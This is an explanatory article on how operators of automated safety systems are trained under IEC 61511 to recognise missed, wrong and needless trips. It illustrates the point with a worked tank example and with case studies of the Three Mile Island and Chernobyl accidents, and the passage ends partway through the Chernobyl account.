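# Training operators to know when automated safety systems should act and when they have failed

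## What automated safety systems do and what operators must know about them

An automated safety system detects a dangerous condition and acts on it without waiting for a person. It may close a valve before a tank overflows in a chemical plant, shut down the reactor in a power station, or correct an aircraft's flight path. Nearly all such systems still leave work to an operator, the person who watches the system while it runs and can intervene. The operator has to step in when the equipment misses the condition or does the wrong thing, and has to decide what to do about dangers for which no automatic action exists.

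Operators need to know when the system should act and how to recognise that it has failed to. The second is harder to teach, because a failed safety system often looks exactly like a working one when no action is needed. A training gap is a condition that an employer relies on operators to handle but has not taught them about or let them practise. The process industries (oil refining, chemicals, gas, paper) have an international standard that lists what operators must learn. Its vocabulary also suits cockpits and reactor control rooms and, less neatly, the work of people who monitor AI agents.

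### The parts of a safety function

The standard is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards for electrical equipment. India adopted the 2003 first edition unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards published Part 1, which sets the requirements, as *Functional Safety* (2009) and Part 2, which gives guidance on applying them, as *Functional Safety* (2008).

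A safety function is one automatic action that protects against one named hazard. Part 2 gives a model specification: close a particular valve within five seconds when the pressure in a particular vessel reaches 100 bar. A chain of equipment carries out the function. A sensor measures the condition, a logic solver (often a small industrial computer) compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a final element, such as a valve or a motor switch, performs the action. If the chain has no backup components, a failure anywhere in it disables the whole function.

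The automatic action is called a trip, and the reading at which it occurs is the trip point. Engineers set the trip point between the normal operating range and the value at which harm begins, leaving a margin for measurement error and the equipment's response time. After a trip, the process normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it. A trip point is the simplest case of a trigger condition, which is any event, reading or pattern that should make the system or the operator act.

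By design, the same reading produces the same action every time, so an operator can learn it. Part 1 allows certain general-purpose controllers to be used in more demanding safety functions based on their past record, and one condition is the absence of artificial intelligence.

Most safety functions sit idle until something else goes wrong, an event called a demand. The standard grades them by their average probability of failing on demand. Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 allows a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each further level divides both limits by ten, up to SIL 4. A function that faces D demands a year and fails with probability P will miss about D × P trips a year. At one demand a year, a SIL 1 function with a failure probability near 1 in 10 will miss a trip roughly every ten years, well within one operator's career.

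D is a design-stage estimate that can become outdated. Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, describes a heater in a small refinery whose designers expected low fuel-gas pressure to trip it about once in thirty years and chose SIL 1. Budget cuts later reduced maintenance of a gas filter from once a quarter to once a year, the filter clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years. Technicians had tested the safety equipment on schedule throughout and nobody had altered it, yet by Grone's calculation the hazard now required SIL 3. The operators had recorded the trips, but only an auditor who reran the original calculation recognized their significance.

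Operators also provide data about the system. *The IEC61508 Operators' hymn sheet* (2017), a plain-language leaflet from an industry group called the 61508 Association, tells them to report every time a safety function acts, and every time one should have acted but did not.

### Control, alarms, bypasses and the stop button

The control system continually adjusts valves and pumps to hold a level or temperature near its target, while a safety function acts only when the process reaches the trip point. Part 1 requires enough separation between the two that a fault in control cannot compromise the protection. Part 2 illustrates how a single fault could otherwise create a danger and disable the protection against it. If one level sensor serves both systems and starts to read low, the controller opens the inlet valve and the tank fills. The trip never comes because it depends on the same false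 reading.

An alarm ends a hazard only if someone hears it, understands it and acts in time. Part 2 therefore allows a plant to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm, unless the plant brings the alarm under the full requirements of the standard. Even the tenfold claim requires a written description of the response, enough time for the operator to carry it out, and assurance that the operator will be trained in it. An alarm can also be a false alarm, raised when the hazard is absent.

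A bypass deliberately disables a safety function, normally for a limited time and typically so that technicians can test or repair part of it while the plant runs. The reading should stay on the screen and the alarms should still sound, but the automatic trip will not occur. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, lists override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting as other names for a bypass. Some engineers distinguish between these terms, but for the operator it matters more that any of them on a display means the automatic protection is off.

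Manual shutdown is a stop started by a person, whether or not the automatic system has acted. Unless the plant's own specification provides otherwise, Part 1 requires a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works independently of the logic solver and drives the final elements directly. The exception exists because some processes have to stop in a set sequence, and their button may work through the logic solver. Operators need to know which kind they have, since only the independent kind still works when the logic solver has failed.

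### Three ways to fail

A failure condition is a state in which a safety system does not act, acts wrongly, or acts when nothing is wrong.

A dangerous failure, in the standard's terms, is one that could stop the system acting when needed. Automatic self-tests, called diagnostics, catch some of these failures and raise an alarm, for example when a sensor goes dead or a signal leaves its possible range. The share they catch is the diagnostic coverage. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ and the coverage is C, undetected ones occur at a rate of (1 − C) × λ. In Part 2's invented example, a steam-heated reactor, diagnostics catch 70% of the pressure sensor's dangerous failures and none of the shut-off valve's. Technicians test that valve every six months. If it sticks the day after a test, it can stay stuck for nearly six months while every light on the panel looks normal, and operators may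 not find out until they need it.

The standard gives less attention to wrong action and has no separate term for it, but it does describe cases. For example, a maintenance crew can replace a valve with one that moves the wrong way when it loses power. Several shutdowns, each safe alone, can overload the same flare or emergency storage tank if they happen together. Part 2 also warns that an operator under stress may stop the wrong unit if shutdown switches look alike and sit side by side.

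A safety system acts needlessly when it trips without a hazard. The standard calls the failure that causes this a "safe failure", which is accurate for the hazard the function guards against. But a needless trip interrupts the process, and someone has to restart it. Operators who have been through several have a reason to want to bypass the function, and a bypassed function would not trip if the hazard did occur. Part 1 requires designers to state a maximum rate of needless trips.

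Operators have to tell these failures apart because each calls for a different response. A missed trip requires an immediate manual shutdown. After a wrong action, somebody has to correct what the system did. After a needless trip, operators usually only have to wait until someone confirms that it was needless. The serious mistake is to treat a justified trip as needless and undo it.

### What the standard requires operators to learn

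Clause 16 of Part 1 covers operation and maintenance, and clause 16.2.4 of the 2003 text deals with operators. Their training must ensure that they understand:

- how the system works, meaning the trip points and the action that follows each;
- the hazard it protects against;
- how to operate every bypass switch, and in what circumstances to use it;
- how to operate manual shutdown and start-up switches, and when;
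- what to do when a diagnostic alarm reports a problem in the safety system itself.

The list is sensible, and two of its items require training on "when" as well as "how". The duty falls on the organisation, since Part 1 places no direct requirements on the individual operator. The list is weak on hidden failures. Its last item covers faults that the equipment detects in itself, but a stuck valve with no diagnostics will never raise that alarm. A careful trainer can cover missed trips under the item on manual shutdown, because a missed trip is plainly one of the times to press the button, but a hurried trainer could cover all five items without ever describing a missed trip.

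Part 2's entire entry for clause 16.2.4 is "No further guidance provided", so companies must decide for themselves how to check their training against their hazards. Under another heading, Part 2 recommends that operators attend the factory test of the logic solver as early training, which is the closest it comes to advice on this. Plans for that test should cover degraded and faulty modes, so it may be an operator's only chance to see the system fail before a failure would have consequences. US law has its own rule on emergency shutdown.

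The second edition of the standard came out in 2016, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) combines it with an amendment of August 2017. Operator training is now in clause 16.2.6. Its opening sentence, as Grone quotes it, is unchanged from 2003: operators "shall be trained on the function and operation" of the system in their area. The item on manual shutdown, quoted by Instrumentation Tools, is also the same. The item on bypasses now covers managing the switches as well as operating them.

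The standard already required operator training in 2003. The clause on training used "shall", and Part 1 makes conformity depend on meeting every requirement in clauses 5 to 19, so a plant that claimed to follow the standard without such training was in breach of it from the start. Grone describes the practices in this part of the standard as recommendations that the second edition turned into requirements, which is mistaken for operator training.

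The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 changed the rules around the training clause more than the clause itself. Control Global's *IEC 61511 second edition updates* lists training records and regularly scheduled competency training among the additions. The rules on bypasses are much more detailed, and IEC (2020), a technical report comparing the editions, has a heading for them under its changes to clause 16. The 2003 edition already required procedures to state what extra precautions a bypass needs. Under the 2016 edition, a plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures (planned, temporary substitutes for the missing protection) are in place and sufficient. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* extends the need for compensating measures to any safety function that is out of service while the hazard is present.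 The operator must receive the procedures to follow before and during the bypass, the steps to take before lifting it, and the maximum time it may last. Every bypass must be authorised and logged.

That makes the bypass item in the training list more specific. Under the 2016 text, operators are expected to know much more than where the key switch is.

### When the operator is part of the safety function

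Some safety functions rely on an operator to act, such as by closing a valve when a sensor raises an alarm. In these cases, Part 1 treats the alarm as part of the safety system. It requires the specification to state how available and how reliable the operator's action is, and the plant must include the operator when calculating the function's performance.

Counting the operator as a link in the chain greatly increases the calculated chance of failure. For small probabilities, the chance that the chain fails is close to the sum of the chances that each link fails. Suppose the sensor and the valve together fail on 1 demand in 200, and the operator misses or mishandles 1 alarm in 10. The total is 0.005 + 0.1 = 0.105, so the function does not meet even SIL 1. Meeting it would require a more reliable operator response, through better displays, more time or better training, because better valves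 would not be enough.

Part 2 says that if an operator's action is part of a safety function, everything needed to perform the action should count as part of it too. Its examples are hardware: the alarm and the shutdown switch. But an operator who does not know what the alarm means, or has no procedure specifying which valve to close, cannot perform the action either. On its plain meaning, "everything needed" therefore includes the procedure and the training. The conditions that Part 2 attaches to alarm claims (a documented response, time to respond, and a trained operator) support this reading. A plant that lets such training lapse has degraded a safety function, just as it would by leaving a sensor unrepaired. The leaflet from The 61508 Association similarly says that operators should be told of any change to a safety function and retrained on it.

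### A tank that keeps filling

In one example, a tank's control valve has stuck open, so the level rises by 2% of the tank's height every minute. An alarm sounds at 80%, a trip should close a separate shut-off valve on the inlet at 90%, and the tank overflows at 100%. An operator who has to take over from the trip needs three minutes to diagnose the problem and stop the flow.

In three minutes the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6%, so the operator must start responding by the time it reaches 100 − 6 = 94%. That happens (94 − 90) ÷ 2 = 2 minutes after the missed trip, so the operator has only two minutes to notice that the trip did not happen. This leaves no margin, because a response begun at 94% stops the flow just as the liquid reaches the rim. Adding one minute of margin lowers the limit to 92% and halves the time for noticing.

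The instruction "Shut down if the trip fails" is too vague to teach, because the operator needs to know what a successful trip looks like. Suppose the shut-off valve takes half a minute to close, and the level may rise by at most another 1% in that time, to 91%. The inflow should then drop to zero and the level should stop rising. If the level is above 91% and liquid is still flowing in, the trip has failed, and the operator can recognise this from the level and inflow readings.

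| Level | Minutes after the alarm | What should happen | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | Alarm sounds | Reduce the inflow with the ordinary controls; check whether the trip is in bypass |
| 90% | 5 | Trip closes the shut-off valve | Watch the inflow and the valve position |
| 91% | 5.5 | Inflow is zero, level steady | If not, press the emergency stop |
| 94% | 7 | | Last moment to start a three-minute response |
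| 100% | 10 | | Overflow |

If the check at 80% shows that the trip is bypassed, the third column no longer applies. No automatic action will occur, so the operator has no reason to wait for 90%. The bypass procedure should already specify the level at which to shut the inlet by hand.

Training also has to cover the fact that the emergency stop may not work. The button bypasses a faulty sensor or a dead logic solver, but it drives the same shut-off valve as the trip. In Part 2's invented reactor, the probabilities of failure on demand are 0.0022 for a single sensor, 0.00013 for the logic solver and 0.0024 for a single valve. About half of the missed trips there would come from the valve, and the button would not help with those. The tank's operator needs a second way to stop the flow, perhaps by switching off the feed pump or closing a hand valve further up the line, and should have practised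 it against the clock. If the walk to the hand valve takes four minutes, both the three-minute figure and the 94% are wrong.

The operator must also know what is in the tank and what an overflow would do, because that determines how much doubt to tolerate before stopping. The response to diagnostic alarms should be planned in advance. Some transmitters send a signal that causes a trip when they break, and others send one that prevents it. For the second kind, Part 2 requires an alarm and an operator trained to get the transmitter repaired quickly. After a missed trip, the tank should stay shut down, with a report filed, until someone has found the fault.

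All of these instructions assume that the level reading is correct. Suppose the display freezes at 78% while the tank keeps filling. If the alarm depends on the same sensor, neither the alarm nor the trip will activate. The last moment to act will come (94 − 78) ÷ 2 = 8 minutes after the real level passes 78%, and nothing on the screen will show it. Operators can spot the failure by noticing that the reading has stopped changing, since at this filling rate it should rise by 10 percentage points in five minutes.

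An operator can check a level reading without a second level sensor by comparing the change in level with the expected rise, which is the inflow minus the outflow, multiplied by the time and divided by the area of the tank's base. Part 2 recommends the same comparison as an automatic diagnostic. If the alarm has its own sensor, the operator can compare the two readings directly. Part 2 requires a separate sensor if the plant relies on the alarm to reduce demands on the trip. With three sensors, the middle reading is the best guide because one faulty sensor cannot change it much.

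A steady error is harder to spot than a frozen display because the reading still moves at the right speed. If the sensor reads 3% low, a displayed 90% is really 93%, and the time for noticing a missed trip shrinks from two minutes to thirty seconds. A second sensor or a gauge on the tank will reveal the error, but the flow comparison will not, because it checks only changes in level, which are still correct. When two readings disagree and there is no time to find out which is right, the operator should use the higher one. Closing the inlet on a false high reading loses some production and may disturb the units upstream, but trusting a false low reading lets the tank overflow.

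## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators who turned down a safety system that was working

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania was losing cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and an automated safety system had started pumping in more. A gauge correctly showed water rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, and the operators wrongly concluded that the circuit held too much water. They cut the pumps back to less than a tenth of their flow, and about half of the reactor core melted.

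President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licensed the plant and its operators, set up its own inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, who reported in January 1980. Both inquiries had to explain why licensed operators had overridden a correct automatic action.

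### A cooling circuit under pressure

The damaged reactor was the station's second unit, built by Babcock & Wilcox. Pumps drove water through the core, where it picked up heat, and then through steam generators, where it passed the heat to a separate circuit that drove the turbine. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), Kemeny explains that the water did not boil at 500 to 600 °F, as it would at 212 °F in an open pan, because the plant kept it under high pressure, like a pressure cooker.

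Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. At the reactor's normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi), it boils at nearly 650 °F. At 1,500 psi it boils just below 600 °F, and at 1,000 psi at about 545 °F. Coolant near 600 °F will therefore start to boil if the pressure drops far enough, even without further heating.

The pressuriser, a tall tank joined to the circuit by a pipe at its base, keeps the pressure steady. It holds water with steam above it. Steam compresses easily, so it absorbs small changes in the volume of the water. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top opens and lets steam out. If the relief valve then fails to shut, operators can close a second valve on the same line, called the block valve.

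High-pressure injection was set to start automatically if the pressure fell to about 1,600 psi, pumping water into the circuit. It protects the core when the circuit leaks, an event called a loss-of-coolant accident. The fuel needs water even after the reactor shuts down because radioactive decay still produces heat, roughly 6% of full power at first and about 1% some hours later.

No instrument measured the water level over the core, so operators inferred it from the pressuriser. If that tank had water in it, the rest of the circuit should be full. This inference holds only if there is no steam elsewhere in the circuit.

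### From four o'clock to twenty past six

Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine tripped. The reactor coolant could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose. The relief valve opened after about three seconds and the reactor shut itself down about five seconds later, both as designed. The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed about thirteen seconds into the event, but it stayed open.

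About two minutes into the accident, the pressure reached the trip point and injection started, sending in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators were watching the pressuriser level, which was climbing fast. About two and a half minutes later they stopped one injection pump and throttled the other, leaving less than 100 gallons a minute. They also opened a drain line further to bring the level down. Meanwhile they were dealing with a different fault. Emergency pumps had started to supply the steam generators, but somebody had left the valves on those lines shut, and the operators did not discover this until eight minutes into the accident.

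Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on a local campaign group's website, puts the loss in the first 100 minutes at about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the circuit's capacity. That is an average of 320 gallons a minute. Injection at 1,000 gallons a minute would have supplied about three times that amount, but injection at under 100 could not keep up. The comparison is rough because the leak rate varied with the pressure and some of the water left through the drain line. However, the President's Commission also concluded that full injection would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open.

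As the pressure kept falling, the coolant began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, so the bubbles pushed water from the rest of the circuit into the pressuriser. Water also flowed into the pressuriser towards the open valve at its top. The pressuriser therefore stayed full or nearly full while the reactor emptied.

The four large pumps that circulated the coolant began to shake because they were now moving a mixture of water and steam. The operators switched off two pumps after 73 minutes and the other two after 100 to protect them from damage. The mixture had still been carrying heat away, but once it stopped moving, the steam collected at the top and the water settled, leaving the upper part of the core dry. The hot metal casing of the fuel reacted with steam and gave off hydrogen, which later burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure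 there by 28 psi.

At 6:22 a.m., two hours and twenty-two minutes after the valve opened, the operators closed the block valve, apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift. That stopped the leak but did not refill the reactor. The people in charge took hours more to understand how badly the core was damaged and to establish stable cooling.

In 1979 the President's Commission estimated that the casing had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. It cited an NRC study that put the amount of melted fuel at between nothing and a few tons. Engineers learned the true amount in the 1980s, when they opened the reactor vessel. The Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling circuit.

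### Rising level and falling pressure

Coolant was pouring out of an open relief valve, which called for action. The right response was to close the block valve and leave the injection pumps running until the circuit was full of water again. Doing nothing would also have saved the core, since the pumps were already injecting water.

The operators' training had given them a strong reason to turn the system down. Instructors and written procedures told them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, which is called "going solid". A full pressuriser has no steam at the top to absorb changes in volume, so a little more water or a slight warming can raise the pressure sharply and damage pipes or valves. The plant's written limits allowed a full pressuriser only during a pressure test. This is a good rule in normal running, and operators apply it often. During a leak, however, it protects against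 the lesser danger, and nobody had told the operators when to stop applying it.

They had also learned about leaks, but only those caused by a pipe breaking elsewhere in the circuit, where water drains from the pressuriser and its level drops along with the pressure. A leak through the top of the pressuriser does not make the level and pressure fall together.

| | Coolant pressure | Pressuriser level | Correct response |
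|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe leaking elsewhere in the circuit | Falls | Falls | Keep injecting |
| Relief valve stuck open | Falls | Falls briefly, then rises | Close the block valve and keep injecting |
| Too much injection, no leak | Rises | Rises | Reduce injection |

The last two rows look alike to an operator who watches only the level, but they differ in pressure. Adding water to an intact circuit squeezes the steam in the pressuriser and raises the pressure. If the level rises while the pressure falls, then, excess water from the pumps cannot be the only cause. The operators had both readings in front of them, but their training had taught them to act on the level and had not taught them to treat the combination as a trigger condition.

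The plant's operators trained on a simulator that Babcock & Wilcox ran in Virginia. It could reproduce start-ups, shutdowns and single faults, but before the accident its programming could not show the pressuriser level rising while the coolant pressure fell. No exercise could therefore show operators that a high level might be a bad sign. The sessions also did not prepare them for several failures at once.

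The written procedures had the same gap. The President's Commission found that the emergency procedure for a relief valve stuck open did not mention that the plant would have a loss-of-coolant accident until someone closed the block valve. An operator could therefore know both that procedure and the one for loss-of-coolant accidents without connecting them. The Commission also judged the procedures for loss-of-coolant accidents and for running the pressuriser inadequate.

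The operators' examination results showed none of this. The plant's training programme met the NRC's standard, and its candidates scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. These covered the same material that the instructors taught, so they did not test subjects that the training left out.

The gap existed partly because the NRC's licensing reviews concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. The NRC assumed that a plant able to survive that could survive anything smaller. This is reasonable for pumps and tanks, which need enough capacity for the worst case, but not for training, because a small leak lasts longer, looks different on the instruments and gives operators time to intervene.

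The information needed to choose better was available. WASH-1400, a 1974 government study, had found that small leaks of about this size were much more likely than large breaks and could do as much harm. By the time of the accident, American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years in total (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The President's Commission concluded from the study's probabilities that an accident like this one should have been expected within that much operation. The NRC had not systematically used the study in its design reviews.

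### A light that showed the command

An operator who knew that the relief valve was open would probably have closed the block valve and ended the accident. A light on the control panel was supposed to show whether the relief valve was open. It came on when the control system sent power to open the valve and went out when the power stopped, but nothing in the circuit sensed the valve's actual position. On 28 March the power stopped and the light went out, so the operators believed that the valve had shut.

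The light correctly showed the electrical command to the valve, but operators took it to show the valve's position, a mistake the panel's design encouraged. One sentence in a training course could have told them what the light was wired to and which other readings to check. Just as the operator in the previous section's tank example confirms a trip by looking for its effect on the inflow, operators here could have looked for signs that steam had stopped leaving the pressuriser.

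One such sign was the temperature of the pipe downstream of the relief valve. About twenty-five minutes into the accident, a sensor there showed about 285 °F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200 °F as an indication of an open valve. But the pipe had been running hot for some time because one of the valves leading into it leaked slightly, and the operators had become used to readings close to 200 °F. They attributed the higher reading to the old leak and to steam left over from the relief valve's normal opening. Operators stop responding to a trigger condition that is present every day, and by running the plant with the leak, its managers had in effect taught them to ignore this one.

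The relief valve emptied into a drain tank whose pressure and temperature would have been a further clue, but those gauges were on the back of the control panel, out of sight from the main desk. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Several instruments went past the end of their scales. The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. According to the President's Commission, Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the control room, had recognised during the design stage that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never resolved the problem. An operator at the plant had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing.

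### The warnings from Davis-Besse

A relief valve had also stuck open eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at Davis-Besse, a new Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the high-pressure injection, apparently because they relied on the level. They closed the block valve about twenty minutes after the relief valve stuck. The incident did no serious harm because the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so its fuel gave off far less heat than it would have at full power.

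Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox who had looked into the incident, saw that the operators had come close to causing an accident. On 1 November 1977 he wrote to colleagues proposing that the company send its customers an instruction that supplied the missing trigger condition and that an operator could learn in a few minutes. Once injection had started, operators should leave it on until the pressure, as well as the level, had recovered and was rising.

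One colleague, Frank Walters, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training. He explained that the training assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction in a loss-of-coolant accident. He was also worried about the pressuriser going solid. Walters wrote this reply sixteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, to someone who had just reported a case that disproved the training's assumption.

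In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, raised the matter in stronger terms in a memorandum that the President's Commission quotes. He wrote that if Davis-Besse had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel possibly damaged. He recommended that operators keep injection running until the coolant was well below its boiling point.

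Dunn's recommendation reached the department that dealt with customers. In August 1978 one of its managers, Donald Hallman, passed it to another part of the company, asking whether leaving the injection on could make the system go solid and cause damage. The question was fair, and a competent engineer could have answered it quickly, but nobody had settled it by March 1979, and the instruction never went out.

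Warnings also came from outside the manufacturer. More than a year before the accident, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, worked out that the water level in the pressuriser could rise while pressure fell. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's committee of outside advisers on reactor safety. In January 1978 an NRC official separately pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. The NRC did not tell any utilities. Its main offices worked largely in isolation, and the President's Commission said the issue of pressuriser level, which staff had raised at several levels of the agency, "fell between the cracks".

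A harmless incident first revealed the training gap, and several people described it correctly. None of them had the authority to send instructions to the operators, and those who did treated the matter as an open technical question with no deadline. The accident revealed the gap again, this time with good data. Babcock & Wilcox had installed a special recorder during the plant's start-up and never removed it, though the NRC did not require plants to have one. Investigators used its record to help work out what had happened.

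### How much of it was operator error

The case against the operators is largely true. They turned down a safety function that was working, and the core would have survived if they had left it alone. The NRC's inspection office reached much the same conclusion in an August 1979 investigation report. The President's Commission also found that operating personnel made improper decisions and failed to take some correct actions, although it included engineers and supervisors in that term.

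But the operators' mistake explains little unless another crew with the same training would have done better. The best evidence comes from Davis-Besse, where a different crew saw the same two readings and also interfered with the injection. Two crews are a small sample, but Walters's reply strengthens the case because it shows that the manufacturer's own staff expected operators with this training to respond that way. Hallman's question strengthens it further. The operators at Three Mile Island had about two and a half minutes to decide whether injection or the risk of going solid should come first, and the people at Babcock & Wilcox had not decided in more than a year with no alarms sounding.

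The operators' actions are harder to defend over the two hours that followed. The Davis-Besse operators closed their block valve after about twenty minutes. At Three Mile Island the pressure stayed low, the pipe below the relief valve stayed hot and the circulating pumps shook, and the operators could have used the pressure and temperature to check whether the coolant was boiling. The rule about going solid explains why they first cut injection, but not why they failed to reconsider for so long. That failure is partly explained by the light that went out, the badly placed gauges and the operators being used to the pipe being hot. Supervisors and engineers who joined during the morning also struggled to work out what was wrong, which suggests that the whole organisation lacked the knowledge and that the first crew were not unusually careless.

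Rogovin's inquiry for the NRC came to a similar view. It accepted that the operators had erred in reducing the injection, but it also listed causes outside their control, including inadequate training, poor procedures, misleading instruments and a badly designed control room. It concluded that the nuclear industry's main weaknesses lay more in management than in equipment.

The remedy had to be a change in what operators were taught. Calling the accident operator error leads to the wrong remedy, telling operators to take more care, when these operators were already careful. They noticed the rising level quickly, remembered what they had learned about it and cut the injection at once. More drilling in the same lessons would have made them cut it sooner. A blanket order never to touch an automatic system would not have been enough either, because injection can also start when there is no leak,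 and then somebody has to turn it down. Operators needed to know which readings justify doing that.

No one can prove that a better instruction would have saved the reactor, because an operator can know a rule and still fail to apply it with a hundred alarms sounding. But Kelly's proposal dealt with exactly the two readings that the operators had in front of them, and it would have forbidden what they did. On 5 April 1979, eight days after the accident and seventeen months after Kelly wrote his memorandum, the NRC sent a similar instruction to the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors, well before the wider changes to nuclear training rules. Operators were not to rely on pressuriser level alone, and in most circumstances they were to keep the injection running until the coolant was at least 50 °F below its boiling point.

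## Chernobyl, 1986: a shutdown system whose own hazard was not taught

At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency stop button for its fourth reactor. Three seconds later the power was rising fast enough to set off alarms, and six seconds after that the instruments indicated a burst fuel channel. The shutdown system probably helped to wreck the reactor, even though the operator had used it for its intended purpose. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators had turned down a safety system that was working properly.

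The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published two accounts of the causes, both by its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). INSAG-1, *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that August. INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), reprints two Soviet investigations from 1991. Nikolai Shteynberg chaired one, for the state safety regulator. Armen Abagyan led the other, whose members included the heads of the two institutes most responsible for the reactor's design.

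### How inserting the rods could raise the power

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which uranium atoms split and release neutrons that split further atoms. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so pushing them into the core slows the reaction. An emergency shutdown, called a scram, pushes all the rods in and should stop the reaction. Engineers describe the reaction by its reactivity. Power rises when reactivity is positive, holds steady when it is zero and falls when it is negative.

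Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, in which cooling water boils in tubes that run through a stack of graphite. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and it absorbs few of them, while water absorbs more. Most of the 211 control rods entered from above through their own water-filled channels, and the designers had attached a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod was out of the core, its graphite displaced water that would have absorbed neutrons. Pushing the rod in then replaced graphite with absorber, which changed the reaction more than replacing water with absorber would have.

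The core was 7 metres high. With a rod fully withdrawn, about 4.5 metres of graphite sat in the middle of the channel, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. A scram from this position weakened the reaction at the top of the core, where absorber entered, but strengthened it at the bottom, where graphite pushed out water. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took roughly three seconds to fill the lowest 1.25 metres. The rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

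A scram could strengthen or weaken the reaction as a whole, depending on where in the core it was strongest. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated that a scram would reduce reactivity if the neutron flux was highest at mid-height, but increase it if the flux was higher towards the top and bottom than in between. Unit 4 had the second pattern that night, and the upper and lower halves of its core were behaving almost like separate reactors.

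Steam could then amplify any rise in power. It absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so extra boiling in the fuel channels increased the reactivity, which raised the power and boiled more water. In normal operation, other effects limited this feedback, but with very few control rods in the core, it became strong enough to overcome those effects.

### A limit with no gauge

Both dangers increased as the operating reactivity margin fell. The margin is the reactivity the reactor would gain if operators withdrew every rod, expressed as a number of standard rods. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* describes it more simply as the number of equivalent control rods still in the core.

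The plant's procedures called for a margin of at least 26 to 30 rods during steady operation at full power. Below 26 the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately. Just before the accident the margin was about 8 according to the Shteynberg commission, and between 6 and 8 according to Abagyan's group. Both figures were calculated afterwards, and nobody in the control room had a current value at the time.

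The control room had no gauge for the reactivity margin. A computer some 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to collect its measurements and calculate the margin. Otherwise, operators had to read the depth of each partly inserted rod, correct each reading and add them up by hand. Falling below the limit of 15 triggered neither an alarm nor an automatic trip. On the morning before the accident the margin had dropped to 13.2, and the operators had kept the reactor running below the limit for hours. Staff wrote in the log that the computer's figure was unreliable because it left out twelve rods, a situation the procedures did not cover.

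Soviet calculations made after the accident, which INSAG-7 reprints, indicate what a scram would have done at different margins:

| Margin, in equivalent rods | First effect of a scram |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 | Weak reduction over the first six seconds |
| 7 | Increase in reactivity for the first eight seconds |

The rule required operators to shut down at a margin of 15, when a scram still worked, though weakly. An operator who missed that point and then discovered a margin of 7 would have followed the same rule by pressing the scram button, and would have made things worse. The procedures did not give a margin below which shutting down this way was unsafe.

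Even an accurate reading of the margin would not have shown how the rods were positioned. A reactor can have a margin of 15 with many rods partly inserted, or with 15 fully inserted and all the others at the top. In the first arrangement, the absorbers are already where they can act at once. In the second, nearly every rod that moves in a scram has a column of water beneath its graphite. Yet the staff apparently believed that a margin above 15 was enough, regardless of the rods' positions.

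### How the margin fell

The operators were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could generate enough electricity to keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. They had planned to run the test with the reactor producing about 700 megawatts of heat, out of a rated 3,200. At 12:28 a.m., while they were switching between control systems, the reactor's power fell to about 30 megawatts.

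After a power reduction, xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core for several hours. The operators had to withdraw more and more control rods to raise the power despite the xenon. They reached 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level.

The procedures could have stopped the operators from raising the power again, but they were ambiguous. After a short shutdown from below half power, operators could raise the power only with a margin of at least 30 rods. After a partial reduction, they could restore it without meeting this requirement. The procedures defined a shutdown as a reduction to zero, but didn't specify whether this meant the neutron reading or the heat output. That night the neutron recorder showed zero for about five minutes while the reactor still gave off some heat. If this counted as a shutdown, the operators should have left the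 reactor off, because the last recorded margin was 26 rods. The Shteynberg commission could not settle which interpretation was correct.

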